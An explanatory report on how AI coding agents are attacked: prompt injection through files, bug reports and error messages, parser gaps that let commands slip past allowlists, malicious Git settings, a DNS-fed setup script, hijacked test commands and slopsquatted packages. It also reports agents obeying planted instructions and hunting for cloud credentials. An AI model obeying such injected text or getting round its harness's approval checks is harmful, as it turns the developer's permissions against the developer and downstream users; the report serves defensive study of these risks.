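# How AI coding agents can be attacked, and how far the damage can spread

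## What a coding agent is and what it is connected to

A coding agent is a language model placed in a program, called a harness, that lets it read and edit files, run commands and repeat these steps until a programming task is done. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google) are harnesses. Each assembles the text that goes to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and applies the user's permissions. The model only produces text, so it can change files and run commands only through the harness.

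An agent usually has the same permissions as whoever started it, which on a developer's laptop can include access to source code, company servers and the accounts used to publish software. It also reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as library code, documentation, bug reports, web pages and error messages. This combination is a security problem because someone who can add text to what the model reads may be able to influence what the harness does with the developer's permissions.

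### From completing code to running commands

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of AI coding tools into three generations. Between 2020 and 2022, tools such as the first GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines inside an editor. From 2022 to 2024, programmers asked chat assistants for code and pasted it into their projects. The agents that arrived from 2024 onwards open files, run shell commands and browse the web. A bad suggestion from the earlier tools did nothing until a person accepted and ran it, but an agent can write and run code within the same task, sometimes before anyone has looked at it.

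The use of coding agents spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that agents leave, such as a co-author line on a recorded change, and estimated adoption at 22% to 29%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on projects created after late August 2025 and found traces in 72% to 76% of them, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects. The new projects are not representative of all software, since many are themselves AI tools. The method also undercounts adoption, because it misses any agent that leaves no trace.

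It is safe to say that a majority of developers use coding agents, and the share could be as high as nine in ten. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the answers to match the global developer population. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals from late April, found only 59% using agents at work at all, up from 31% a year before. Including non-programmers does not explain the lower figure, because the share among full-stack developers was also 59%. In October, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported 66%, but only among those who already use AI. People choose to take part in that annual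 survey, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions, and they hear of it mostly through Stack Overflow's own channels.

### One request through the loop

When a developer opens a project in a terminal and types "fix the failing test", much the same steps follow in every harness. OpenAI has documented each step of its own harness in unusual detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026).

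First the harness assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. It starts with a system message, which sets the model's general behaviour. The tool descriptions follow, giving a name, a short explanation and the expected arguments for each action the model may request. One tool runs shell commands, another searches the web, and the user may have added more. The harness then adds instructions written for the particular model, a message about what the harness permits, the standing instructions from any rules files, a note of the current folder, and finally the developer's four words.

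Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from most weight to least, are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". Codex gives the standing instructions the "user" role, the same role as the request the developer typed.

The model now produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the listed tools. Here it would probably call the shell tool with the command that runs the project's tests. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, then runs the command, refuses it or requests the developer's approval. If the command runs, the harness adds the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The output shows which test failed and in which file. The model requests that file, then an edit to it, then a second test run. When the tests pass, the model produces an ordinary message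 instead of a tool call, and control returns to the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, Bolin notes, and the prompt grows with each one because every new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. A file the agent opens in its second step therefore stays in the model's input until the conversation gets too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. By then the developer's request is a tiny fraction of the text, and most of the rest came from the project, the tools and the commands.

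### What surrounds the agent

On a laptop, the agent's most direct connection is to the shell, the command line through which a developer controls the machine. Unless restricted, a command the agent runs there has all the developer's permissions. It can install software, contact other computers and read any file the developer can read.

The project folder holds source code, and increasingly it also holds material meant for the agent:

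- A rules file is a text file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursor/rules, that the harness loads without being asked. A team might use one to say which test command to run.
- A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it, for example when it has to fill in a company's release notes.
- A hook is a command in a settings file that the harness runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. The model does not have to request it.

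Claude Code looks for settings, hooks, skills and rules in folders called .claude, which Anthropic says can be in the developer's home directory and in the project itself, so whoever writes the project can supply some of the agent's configuration.

Developers' tools tend to keep their secrets in the home directory, alongside agent settings. A secret is a password, token or key that grants access to a system. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page on what Claude Code may do without asking, lists SSH keys (which log a developer into other machines), cloud credentials, browser profiles and shell history among the sensitive stores whose contents should not end up in a published change. Other secrets are in environment variables, named values that the shell passes to every program it starts, including the ones an agent starts. Some agents can also operate a web browser, which is often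 already signed in to email, code hosting and company systems.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. One server might let the agent search a bug tracker, and another might let it query a database. Many run on the developer's own machine. Their tools appear in the prompt beside the built-in ones, but the same protection may not cover them. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

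Programmers had shells, keys and signed-in browsers long before they had agents, and Gumbley and Ryan observe in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers' machines were already a weak point. Developers work with elevated privileges and bring outside components into systems that customers depend on. An attacker who takes over the assistant can use those privileges to move from the laptop to production, the live systems that serve users.

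Agents also run in build pipelines (often called CI/CD), the automated systems that test, package, sign and release software. An agent there may start automatically and run unattended whenever somebody files a bug report or proposes a change. The pipeline has no home directory full of personal files, but it does have valuable credentials and permissions. A repository token lets the job read the project's code and, depending on its settings, change it. Stored secrets give access to cloud accounts and package registries, the public services from which other programmers download components. Release rights allow the pipeline to publish a new version, which users may then install automatically because they trust the publisher.

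In Stack Overflow's October survey, only 20% of people who develop with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. But that figure measures what people use AI for, not what it can access. An agent whose only job is to sort bug reports can still have access to a token that lets it change the code.

### Who approves an action

A harness can limit an agent by requiring approval before an action or by restricting what the action can access. The second kind of limit is a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine blocks access to files and networks outside a set boundary. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each. Its sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and its approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, Codex has no network access and can usually write only within the current workspace.

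Neither limit depends on how the model behaves. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. A line in CLAUDE.md can change what the model attempts but cannot expand what Claude Code allows.

Claude Code has six permission modes, which cover most of the range found in other products.

| Mode | What happens without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent reads project files and runs read-only commands. Most edits, other commands and network requests need approval. |
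| Accept edits | The agent also edits files, and moves or deletes them, inside the working folder. |
| Plan | The agent explores and writes a plan. Edits normally wait until the user approves it. |
| Auto | Reads and edits in the working folder go ahead. A second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions in the user's place. |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance go ahead. The harness refuses the rest, which suits a build pipeline. |
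| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once, with no review. |

Codex has a similar range of permission settings. Under OpenAI's "on-request" setting, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks the user before going outside it. Under "never", the agent doesn't ask but the sandbox stays in place, and full access removes the sandbox as well. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an intermediate option, in which a reviewer agent decides on requests to leave the sandbox instead of the user.

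Coding agents are moving towards asking users fewer questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview for one class of customer. By late November 2026 it was the default mode for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan. Its classifier blocks, among many other things, commands that download code and immediately run it, changes to production systems and attempts to send sensitive data outside. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It also warns that, unlike a written deny rule, an instruction given in conversation, such as "don't push", can be lost when the harness shortens a long session.

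In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked unapproved changes to their systems. Those answers may describe current practice less well now that auto mode is the default. Manual approval has its own weakness, because after many harmless requests people click yes without reading. Gumbley and Ryan call this approval fatigue.

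### Prompt injection, attack surface and blast radius

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when the text arrives in a file, web page or tool result rather than from the user. In the example of the developer with the failing test, suppose the agent looks up the error in a public bug report where a stranger has added a paragraph telling any AI assistant to copy the developer's cloud credentials into a reply. The injection has worked if the model then requests those actions. It can work because instructions and ordinary data reach the model as one stream of text.

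A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it. Connecting a coding agent to an MCP server that reads a public bug tracker enlarges this surface, even if the server has no programming errors, because anyone who can file a bug can then put text in the model's input.

The blast radius is everything that can be harmed once one component is compromised. An agent confined to a copy of one project, with no network access or secrets, can ruin only that copy. If the same agent has a key that publishes a popular package, the harm can reach everyone who installs the next version. The blast radius and the agent's exposure to attackers can change independently. For example, removing the publishing key shrinks the blast radius but leaves the bug tracker as open to strangers as before.

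### Kinds of evidence

Reasoning from an agent's design can show that a route of attack exists, but not how often it works. Vulnerability reports document flaws in particular versions, and the makers have since fixed many of them. Measuring success rates requires controlled experiments, whose results depend on the models, tasks and attacks the researchers chose. Measurements of deployed systems show how common a risky setup is, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Recorded incidents are the best evidence that attackers carry out these attacks and that people are harmed, although victims do not report every case. Tests of defences show how much a defence helps, at least against the attacks the testers tried.

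## Reasoning from the design: how text becomes a command

One can argue that coding agents are exposed to attack from their design alone. The model cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data, and the harness acts on the model's output with the developer's full authority.

### One stream of text

A language model reads the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The labels that mark a message as "system" or "user" are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model tend to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing inside the model stops a sentence in a file from influencing the output in the same way as the developer's request.

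Older software had a similar problem with SQL, a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a poorly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour certain instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't separate instructions from data the way parameterised queries do. Some experimental designs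 create that separation outside the model, by keeping untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions.

A further difficulty is that coding agents are supposed to follow some of the instructions they find. A project's README file explains how to run the tests, and an error message may name a missing package. An agent that ignored all such text would be of little use, so agents have to work out whose instruction they are reading and whether the developer would want it carried out.

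*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example of how hard that can be. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and must be replaced in a particular source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can use it to forge logins. But the edit is to an ordinary source file in the part of the project the developer asked about, and nothing in the notice looks like malware.

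Bouras and colleagues treat the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings as trusted, and everything from the project or command output as untrusted. That makes AGENTS.md untrusted, since any contributor to the project can change it. Yet Codex gives its contents the same role as the request the developer typed.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name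 of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, because that code had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

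The operating system let this happen because it relied on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone it recognises. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whose account the program is running under, and the program presents no credential for that particular purpose. The system treats a coding agent's unsandboxed shell commands the same way, whether the idea for a command came from the developer or from a comment in a downloaded library.

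Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not have given it one for the billing records without already having one.

This remedy can limit what a harness will carry out, but it does not make the model better at telling who wrote each instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three changes since Hardy's compiler: the deputy's decisions are now probabilistic, its authority comes through a chain of people, programs and services, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call to the system. David C concludes that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe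 Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists as an open problem how to make an agent's authority depend on where an instruction came from as well as on the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential gives access to a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases where the agent has rights that the user commanding it lacks, as when an employee without access to salary records gets them by asking the company's agent. By that definition, an agent on a developer's own laptop would not qualify, because it has the same rights as the developer. An agent that reads bug reports in a build pipeline could qualify, because it may hold a token that lets it change the project's code, which a stranger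 filing a report cannot do.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can use two rules of thumb to apply this reasoning to a particular setup. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises removing one of the three. Willison argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks is not enough, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through.

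The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that deletes a database or plants a flaw in a program does not need to send anything out, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
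- C: it changes state (alters files, records or settings) or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does.

Here is how an ordinary coding session compares with a chatbot that has no tools.

| Property | Agent fixing a failing test on a laptop | Chatbot without tools |
|---|---|---|
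| Untrusted content | Library code, test output, web pages about the error | Only what the user pastes in |
| Private data | Source code, keys in the home directory, environment variables | Only what the user pastes in |
| Sending data out | Network commands, package installs, published changes | Normally none |
| Changing state | Edits files and runs programs | None |

The coding session meets all the conditions of both rules. Turning off network access, as Codex does by default for the commands it runs, removes much of the agent's ability to send data out, but it does not remove property C, because editing files is the agent's job. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks could still succeed against assistants with no direct terminal access, by putting harmful calls into source code that the developer would later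 run.

A developer who follows Meta's rule must therefore give up A, give up B or supervise the agent. Meta's example of a coding agent gives up A. It has access to production systems, but a filter lets it read only material whose authorship the company can trace, and people review anything wrongly excluded. This could suit a large company working on its own code, but a developer who depends on open-source libraries constantly reads text written by strangers. It is more practical to give up B by having the agent work on an isolated copy with no keys in it. Even so, Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in the Hacker News discussion *New prompt injection papers*, objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent with no secrets can still do harm, for instance by adding a back door to code that other people will install.

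If a user pastes an attacker's text into the chatbot, that text can spoil the answer, but a person still has to act on the answer. The one exception is a chat window that loads images from the web or displays links, because the address of an image or link can carry data to the attacker's server.

Many chat products now have tools, so the word "chatbot" is a poor guide to the risk. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a flaw in the regular Claude chat, which can remember past conversations and fetch web pages. Anthropic had limited which pages Claude could open, but still let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that obtained the user's name, home city and employer by leading the model through links one letter at a time. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

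### A chain of factors

The two rules show whether a setup is exposed but not how much harm to expect. A rough estimate multiplies five factors:

**expected harm = exposures × share that are malicious × chance the model complies × chance controls fail × harm within reach**

The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the calculation works for one developer over a year.

| Factor | Invented value | Result so far | What it describes |
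|---|---|---|---|
| Projects opened | 1,000 | 1,000 exposures | Attack surface |
| Share that are poisoned | 1 in 1,000 | 1 poisoned project | Attack surface |
| Chance the model complies | 2% | 0.02 hijacked sessions | Attack surface |
| Chance controls fail | 50% | 0.01 compromises | Attack surface |
| Harm within reach | Depends on the machine | 0.01 × that harm | Blast radius |

One developer would expect a compromise about once in a hundred years. A firm with 5,000 such developers would expect 50 a year.

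Strictly, only the number of exposures measures the size of the attack surface, and the next three factors determine how often an attack through it succeeds. The last factor is the blast radius, which can vary greatly between machines. If 49 of the firm's 50 compromises reach a disposable copy of a project and one reaches the key that signs the firm's software, that one could easily account for most of the harm. Some controls affect two factors, such as a sandbox, which can stop an attack or limit the damage from one that gets through.

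The multiplication makes the risk look steadier than it would be. Developers in one firm tend to use the same few models and libraries, so a text that works on one agent will probably work on many, and the firm might have several quiet years followed by hundreds of compromises in a week. Attackers can also raise the chance of compliance by practising on their own copy of the agent. If each wording has an independent 2% chance of working, someone who tries 100 wordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

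### Do agents add anything new?

The strongest objection is that developers already run strangers' code. Installing a package can run its author's scripts, and building a project runs its build scripts. Running the tests also runs everything they import, which Bouras and colleagues acknowledge as a limit on their own defence. Hardy noted that a program runs with the authority of whoever starts it, which is how Trojan horses work. An attacker whose code will run with the tests gains little by also hiding instructions for the agent.

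Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that many of the serious failures in harnesses are classical software problems, such as file paths that lead outside the permitted folder, permitted commands that start forbidden ones, and exposed credentials. Agents make these failures happen faster by chaining tools, but the remedy is still to enforce limits where programs open files and make connections.

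Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, warns about agents with an example that also fits the objection well. A package's documentation says the tests need some extra files and recommends a second package to download them, but the second package steals data. A human programmer who followed the same documentation would lose the same data.

A fair estimate should therefore count only compromises that would not have happened without the agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the poisoned projects also contained an install script that would have compromised the developer anyway. Then only 25 of the firm's 50 compromises are due to agents.

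But the objection applies only to material the developer was going to run. A bug report, a web page or a line in a log was nearly harmless when only people read it. Now each can carry an attack to an agent that reads it, and there are far more of them than projects to open. The attack need not contain code, so a scanner that looks for malicious programs may find nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that a neutral sentence presenting the harmful step as routine preparation can be enough.

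An agent also adapts to the machine it is on. When Liu and colleagues planted an instruction to find cloud credentials, the assistant began by searching the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the home directory. Traditional malware follows a fixed script and may fail if the machine is not set up as its author expected. But a well-written script checks the usual places, so the agent's advantage is probably largest on unusual machines.

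Finally, agents often work with nobody watching. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight. An install script also runs whether or not anyone is watching, but a programmer used to decide which package to install or which command from a forum to try, and might have noticed something odd.

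The objection is stronger when applied to how far the damage can spread. A malicious install script on a laptop has the same permissions as an agent there, so the agent mostly adds ways for an attacker to get in. The agent increases the possible damage when somebody connects it to a system that the developer's other programs could not reach, such as a production database.

### What the design cannot tell us

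The design shows that an attack can work, but not how often each step in the chain succeeds. The assistants in Liu and colleagues' tests followed planted instructions 41% to 84% of the time, while newer Claude models resisted all 720 attempts in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned. The argument about the token stream applies equally to both. After the Claude result, an Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wanted more independent confirmation first.

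They disagree partly about how low the compliance rate must be for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and that depends on the other factors. In the invented firm, a 2% rate leads to 50 compromises a year. At 0.002%, with everything else unchanged, the firm would expect one every twenty years.

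## Vulnerability reports: running shell commands

Many published flaws in coding agents involve the step where the agent runs the model's output as a command. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's approval step for shell commands. Ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot, had 58 of them, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had the other 113.

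### How a string becomes a process

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test wants to search the project's files.

1. The model produces a tool call containing a command, which at this point is only a string of text.
2. The harness parses the string, meaning that it works out which separate commands the string contains.
3. The harness compares each command with its rules. An allowlist names the commands that may run without a question to the user, and a denylist names those the harness must refuse.
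4. If every command is on the allowlist, the harness goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the user or refuses.
5. The harness hands the original string to a shell such as Bash. The shell parses it again by its own rules and starts the programs with the user's privileges.
6. Each program interprets the file names and options that came with its name.

The harness approves a command based on how it parses the string, but the shell parses the string again before running it. Li found this design in all eight agents tested. An attacker can look for a string that the harness and the shell parse differently, or for a permitted program that can do more than the rules were meant to allow.

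### Why matching on text is weak

A shell is a small programming language. One line can chain several commands together or nest one inside another, and the harness has to find them all. Some commands are built-ins, which the shell runs without starting a separate program, so a check that looks for programs can miss them. Many ordinary tools also have options that make them write a file or launch another program.

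Li ran each test string through the vendor's unmodified checker, then through Bash in an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe relied on the same open-source parser, which had a defect that could hide the second of two commands. Even an explicit rule against the hidden command had no effect, because the tools never applied the rule to it.

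A more widespread problem required no parsing error. One standard tool for removing repeated lines accepts a second file name and writes its output there. Six of the eight checkers approved it as read-only even when the output file was outside the project. Li built 55 such commands from tools that the rules allowed for inspecting files, and also tried 161 harmless read-only commands.

| Agent | Rule-breaking strings allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands held for approval |
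|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | 11% |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 17% |
| Codex | 39 | 23% |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 4% |
| OpenCode | 41 | 2% |
| Roo Code | 41 | 2% |
| Cline | 44 | Not comparable |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 2% |

Asking for approval more often did not reliably make an agent safer. Codex held up more harmless commands than any other agent, yet still allowed 39 of the 55 bad ones. Mistral Vibe has hand-written guards for 15 tools, but 20 command strings got past them.

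In Codex, a matching allow rule also switched off the sandbox, even if the user had chosen its read-only mode. With the sandbox running and no allow rules, none of the 55 strings changed a file. Users who added rules to avoid a few clicks therefore lost the sandbox's stronger protection without being told.

Li then had two recent models request such commands in the real products with restrictions in force, and the commands had their forbidden effect in 56 of 66 trials. In six of the other ten, the model declined to run anything. Only Qwen Code's checks blocked a command exactly as Li had written it. The trials did not measure how often an attacker can get a model to request such a command. Li reported the new flaws on 22 November 2026 and gave the vendors 90 days to fix them, so some may still be open.

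*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reaches the same diagnosis as *ParseGap*. It traces three allowlist bypasses to the mistaken assumption that the text of a command reveals what it will do. OpenClaw's developers patched the three as separate bugs in February. In one of them, the checker and the shell interpreted a line break inside quotation marks differently.

Codex had a similar flaw with PowerShell, a shell common on Windows. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, Codex misread a PowerShell symbol and let a file-writing command run without approval. That command could change Codex's configuration, and the changed configuration could start an attacker's program the next time Codex loaded it. The sandbox stayed on, however, and its default settings on macOS and Linux could block the write. OpenAI fixed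 the flaw in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program.

### Cursor and the commands it did not check

The best-known case involving shell built-ins is CVE-2026-22708 in Cursor. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that certain built-ins ran without approval even when the user's allowlist was empty. An attacker could use them to change environment variables, some of which determine what other program a program runs for a given task, such as displaying long text.

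The attack could therefore happen in two stages. First, injected text led the agent to change a variable, which it could do without asking the user. Later, the agent requested a familiar command, perhaps one already on the allowlist. The user saw nothing unusual, but the command launched the attacker's program. In other versions of the attack, the built-in alone was enough, because the shell ran code hidden in its arguments.

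Researchers described this use of environment variables in 2020, but at the time the attacker needed access to the victim's machine. A coding agent that follows injected text can give the attacker that access.

Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists version 2.3 as the first fixed version and describes the flaw as affecting only users who had turned on automatic running with an allowlist. Cursor now asks the user about any command its parser cannot classify. Its security guidance describes the allowlist as "best-effort" and "not a security guarantee". Lisichkin recommends replacing allowlists with sandboxes.

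### Git settings that start a program

Some shell commands run without any request from the model. When a developer opens a folder, many harnesses run Git, the standard program for recording changes to code, to find out which files have changed. One of Git's performance settings takes a command as its value, and Git reads that setting from a file in the project's hidden .git folder. An attacker who wrote that file can therefore choose a program for Git to run, without using prompt injection. The program starts outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt, and in some agents it starts before the user has said whether to trust the folder.

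On 1 September 2026 the firm Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this type in seven agents. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that four were still unpatched at publication. The vendors' replies below come mainly from a developer's blog post, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026).

| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 | Vendor's reply |
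|---|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Acknowledged the flaw and published an advisory |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command-line program) | Published three CVEs for flaws of this type |
| Cursor | Fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed by 2.1.196 | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Unpatched | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
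| Qwen Code | Unpatched | Accepted the report |
| Grok Build | Unpatched | Closed it as a duplicate of a report classed as "informative" |
| Hermes Agent | Unpatched | No assessment after six contacts |

The attack works only if the victim receives the project with its .git folder intact, as in a zip file or on a shared drive. An ordinary clone, the usual way to download a project with Git, does not copy the dangerous setting. This rules out most open-source downloads, but developers do receive archives from clients and colleagues.

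Microsoft had fixed the same flaw in its VS Code editor in 2021 by not running Git commands until the user trusted the folder. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026. According to paddo, the later fix removes dangerous settings at each place where Claude Code calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git therefore needs the same protection, and the cloud review command lacked it. When paddo tested a newer version in September, the startup attack no longer worked, but the test did not cover the cloud review command.

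### What the reports prove

Vendors and researchers disagree about which of these problems count as vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another Manifold report, about a Cursor feature that ran a command from a project file before the trust prompt. This file did arrive with an ordinary clone. Cursor changed the behaviour within three days, then closed the report as "informative", meaning it had no security impact, and published no advisory. One of its reasons was that the user had to open an attacker's project. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening other people's projects. Manifold has the better argument, since a trust prompt is of little use if the project's commands run first.

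A vulnerability report proves that an attack path exists in a named version under stated conditions. It does not show how many people ran that version with those settings, how often a model would follow the injected text, or whether any attacker used the path. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" for the Cursor built-ins flaw and the Codex PowerShell flaw. But it assessed the Cursor flaw on the day Pillar published its findings and the PowerShell flaw a day after OpenAI published its record, so neither assessment rules out later attacks. For the main Git flaw in Codex, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) gives an estimated chance of exploitation below 1% and shows no entry in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack.

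Counting advisories is also a poor way to compare products. A popular open-source agent attracts more researchers, and a vendor that fixes flaws without publishing advisories adds nothing to its count. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, which suggests these flaws were easy enough to find that attackers could have found them too.

### A project with nothing for a scanner to find

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes an attack that Mozilla's 0DIN security researchers demonstrated in mid-2026. A developer asks Claude Code to get a downloaded project running. Claude Code follows the project's setup notes, and a package stops with an error message that recommends an initialisation command. Claude Code runs the command, which starts a script that looks up a value in the internet's address system (DNS) and executes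 it. This gives the attacker an interactive shell on the developer's machine. The attack does not depend on a parsing error or a hidden setting.

The attacker's instructions were in the DNS record, so a scan of the project could not find them, and the attacker could change them at any time. The researchers describe the project as free of malicious code. The project did not contain the final payload, but a careful reader of the script would have noticed that it executed whatever the DNS lookup returned. Claude Code received only a routine error with a suggested fix.

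The demonstration shows that the attack chain works, but not how often Claude Code would complete it. It also doesn't show how many extra victims the agent would create, since a programmer in a hurry might have followed the same advice.

### Running the tests

An attacker may need only an ordinary command, because running a project's tests runs code its contributors wrote. The command looks the same whether or not that code is malicious. Developers also have good reason to put the command on the allowlist, because an agent may run the tests dozens of times in one task.

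Even a much stricter checker cannot solve this by reading the command. Li built one that permits only approved options for each tool and runs its parsed version of the command directly, without a shell. Its guarantee about which files and programs a command can touch excludes npm, pytest and make, common tools for installing, testing and building software, because they run code that the checker has not examined.

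Attackers have already used this route. According to *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, the worm replaced a project's test command with one that started the malware for anyone who ran the tests. Measuring how often agents run such altered tests requires controlled experiments.

### Installing packages, including ones the model invented

Installing a package can be just as dangerous, because its author's install script can run before the project uses any of the package's code. An allowlist entry that permits installing any package therefore permits running code from every author on the registry.

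Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers one of these invented names and waits for a model to suggest it again. An agent's install command fails harmlessly while the name is unregistered, but once an attacker has registered it, the command succeeds and may run malware. Checking that a package exists therefore doesn't show that it's safe.

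In the newest measurement, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were for packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) drew on almost 200,000 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A comparable study of 2024 models found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The large gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least for the one open model in the new test, but the best models have barely improved.

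All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules block some of the names from being registered.

Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. Of 2,282 names, 25 had become real packages within about six months, and one of those had contained malware. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. If the models used all the invented names equally often, between one in 2,000 and one in 63,000 package mentions would point to a malicious package registered in that period. The risk to one developer is small, but there could still be many infections across millions of agent sessions. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

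These figures come from models answering questions without tools. A coding agent can search a registry or read the project's list of packages, which should lead it to invent fewer names. Churilov collected the answers in April 2026, and more capable models have appeared since.

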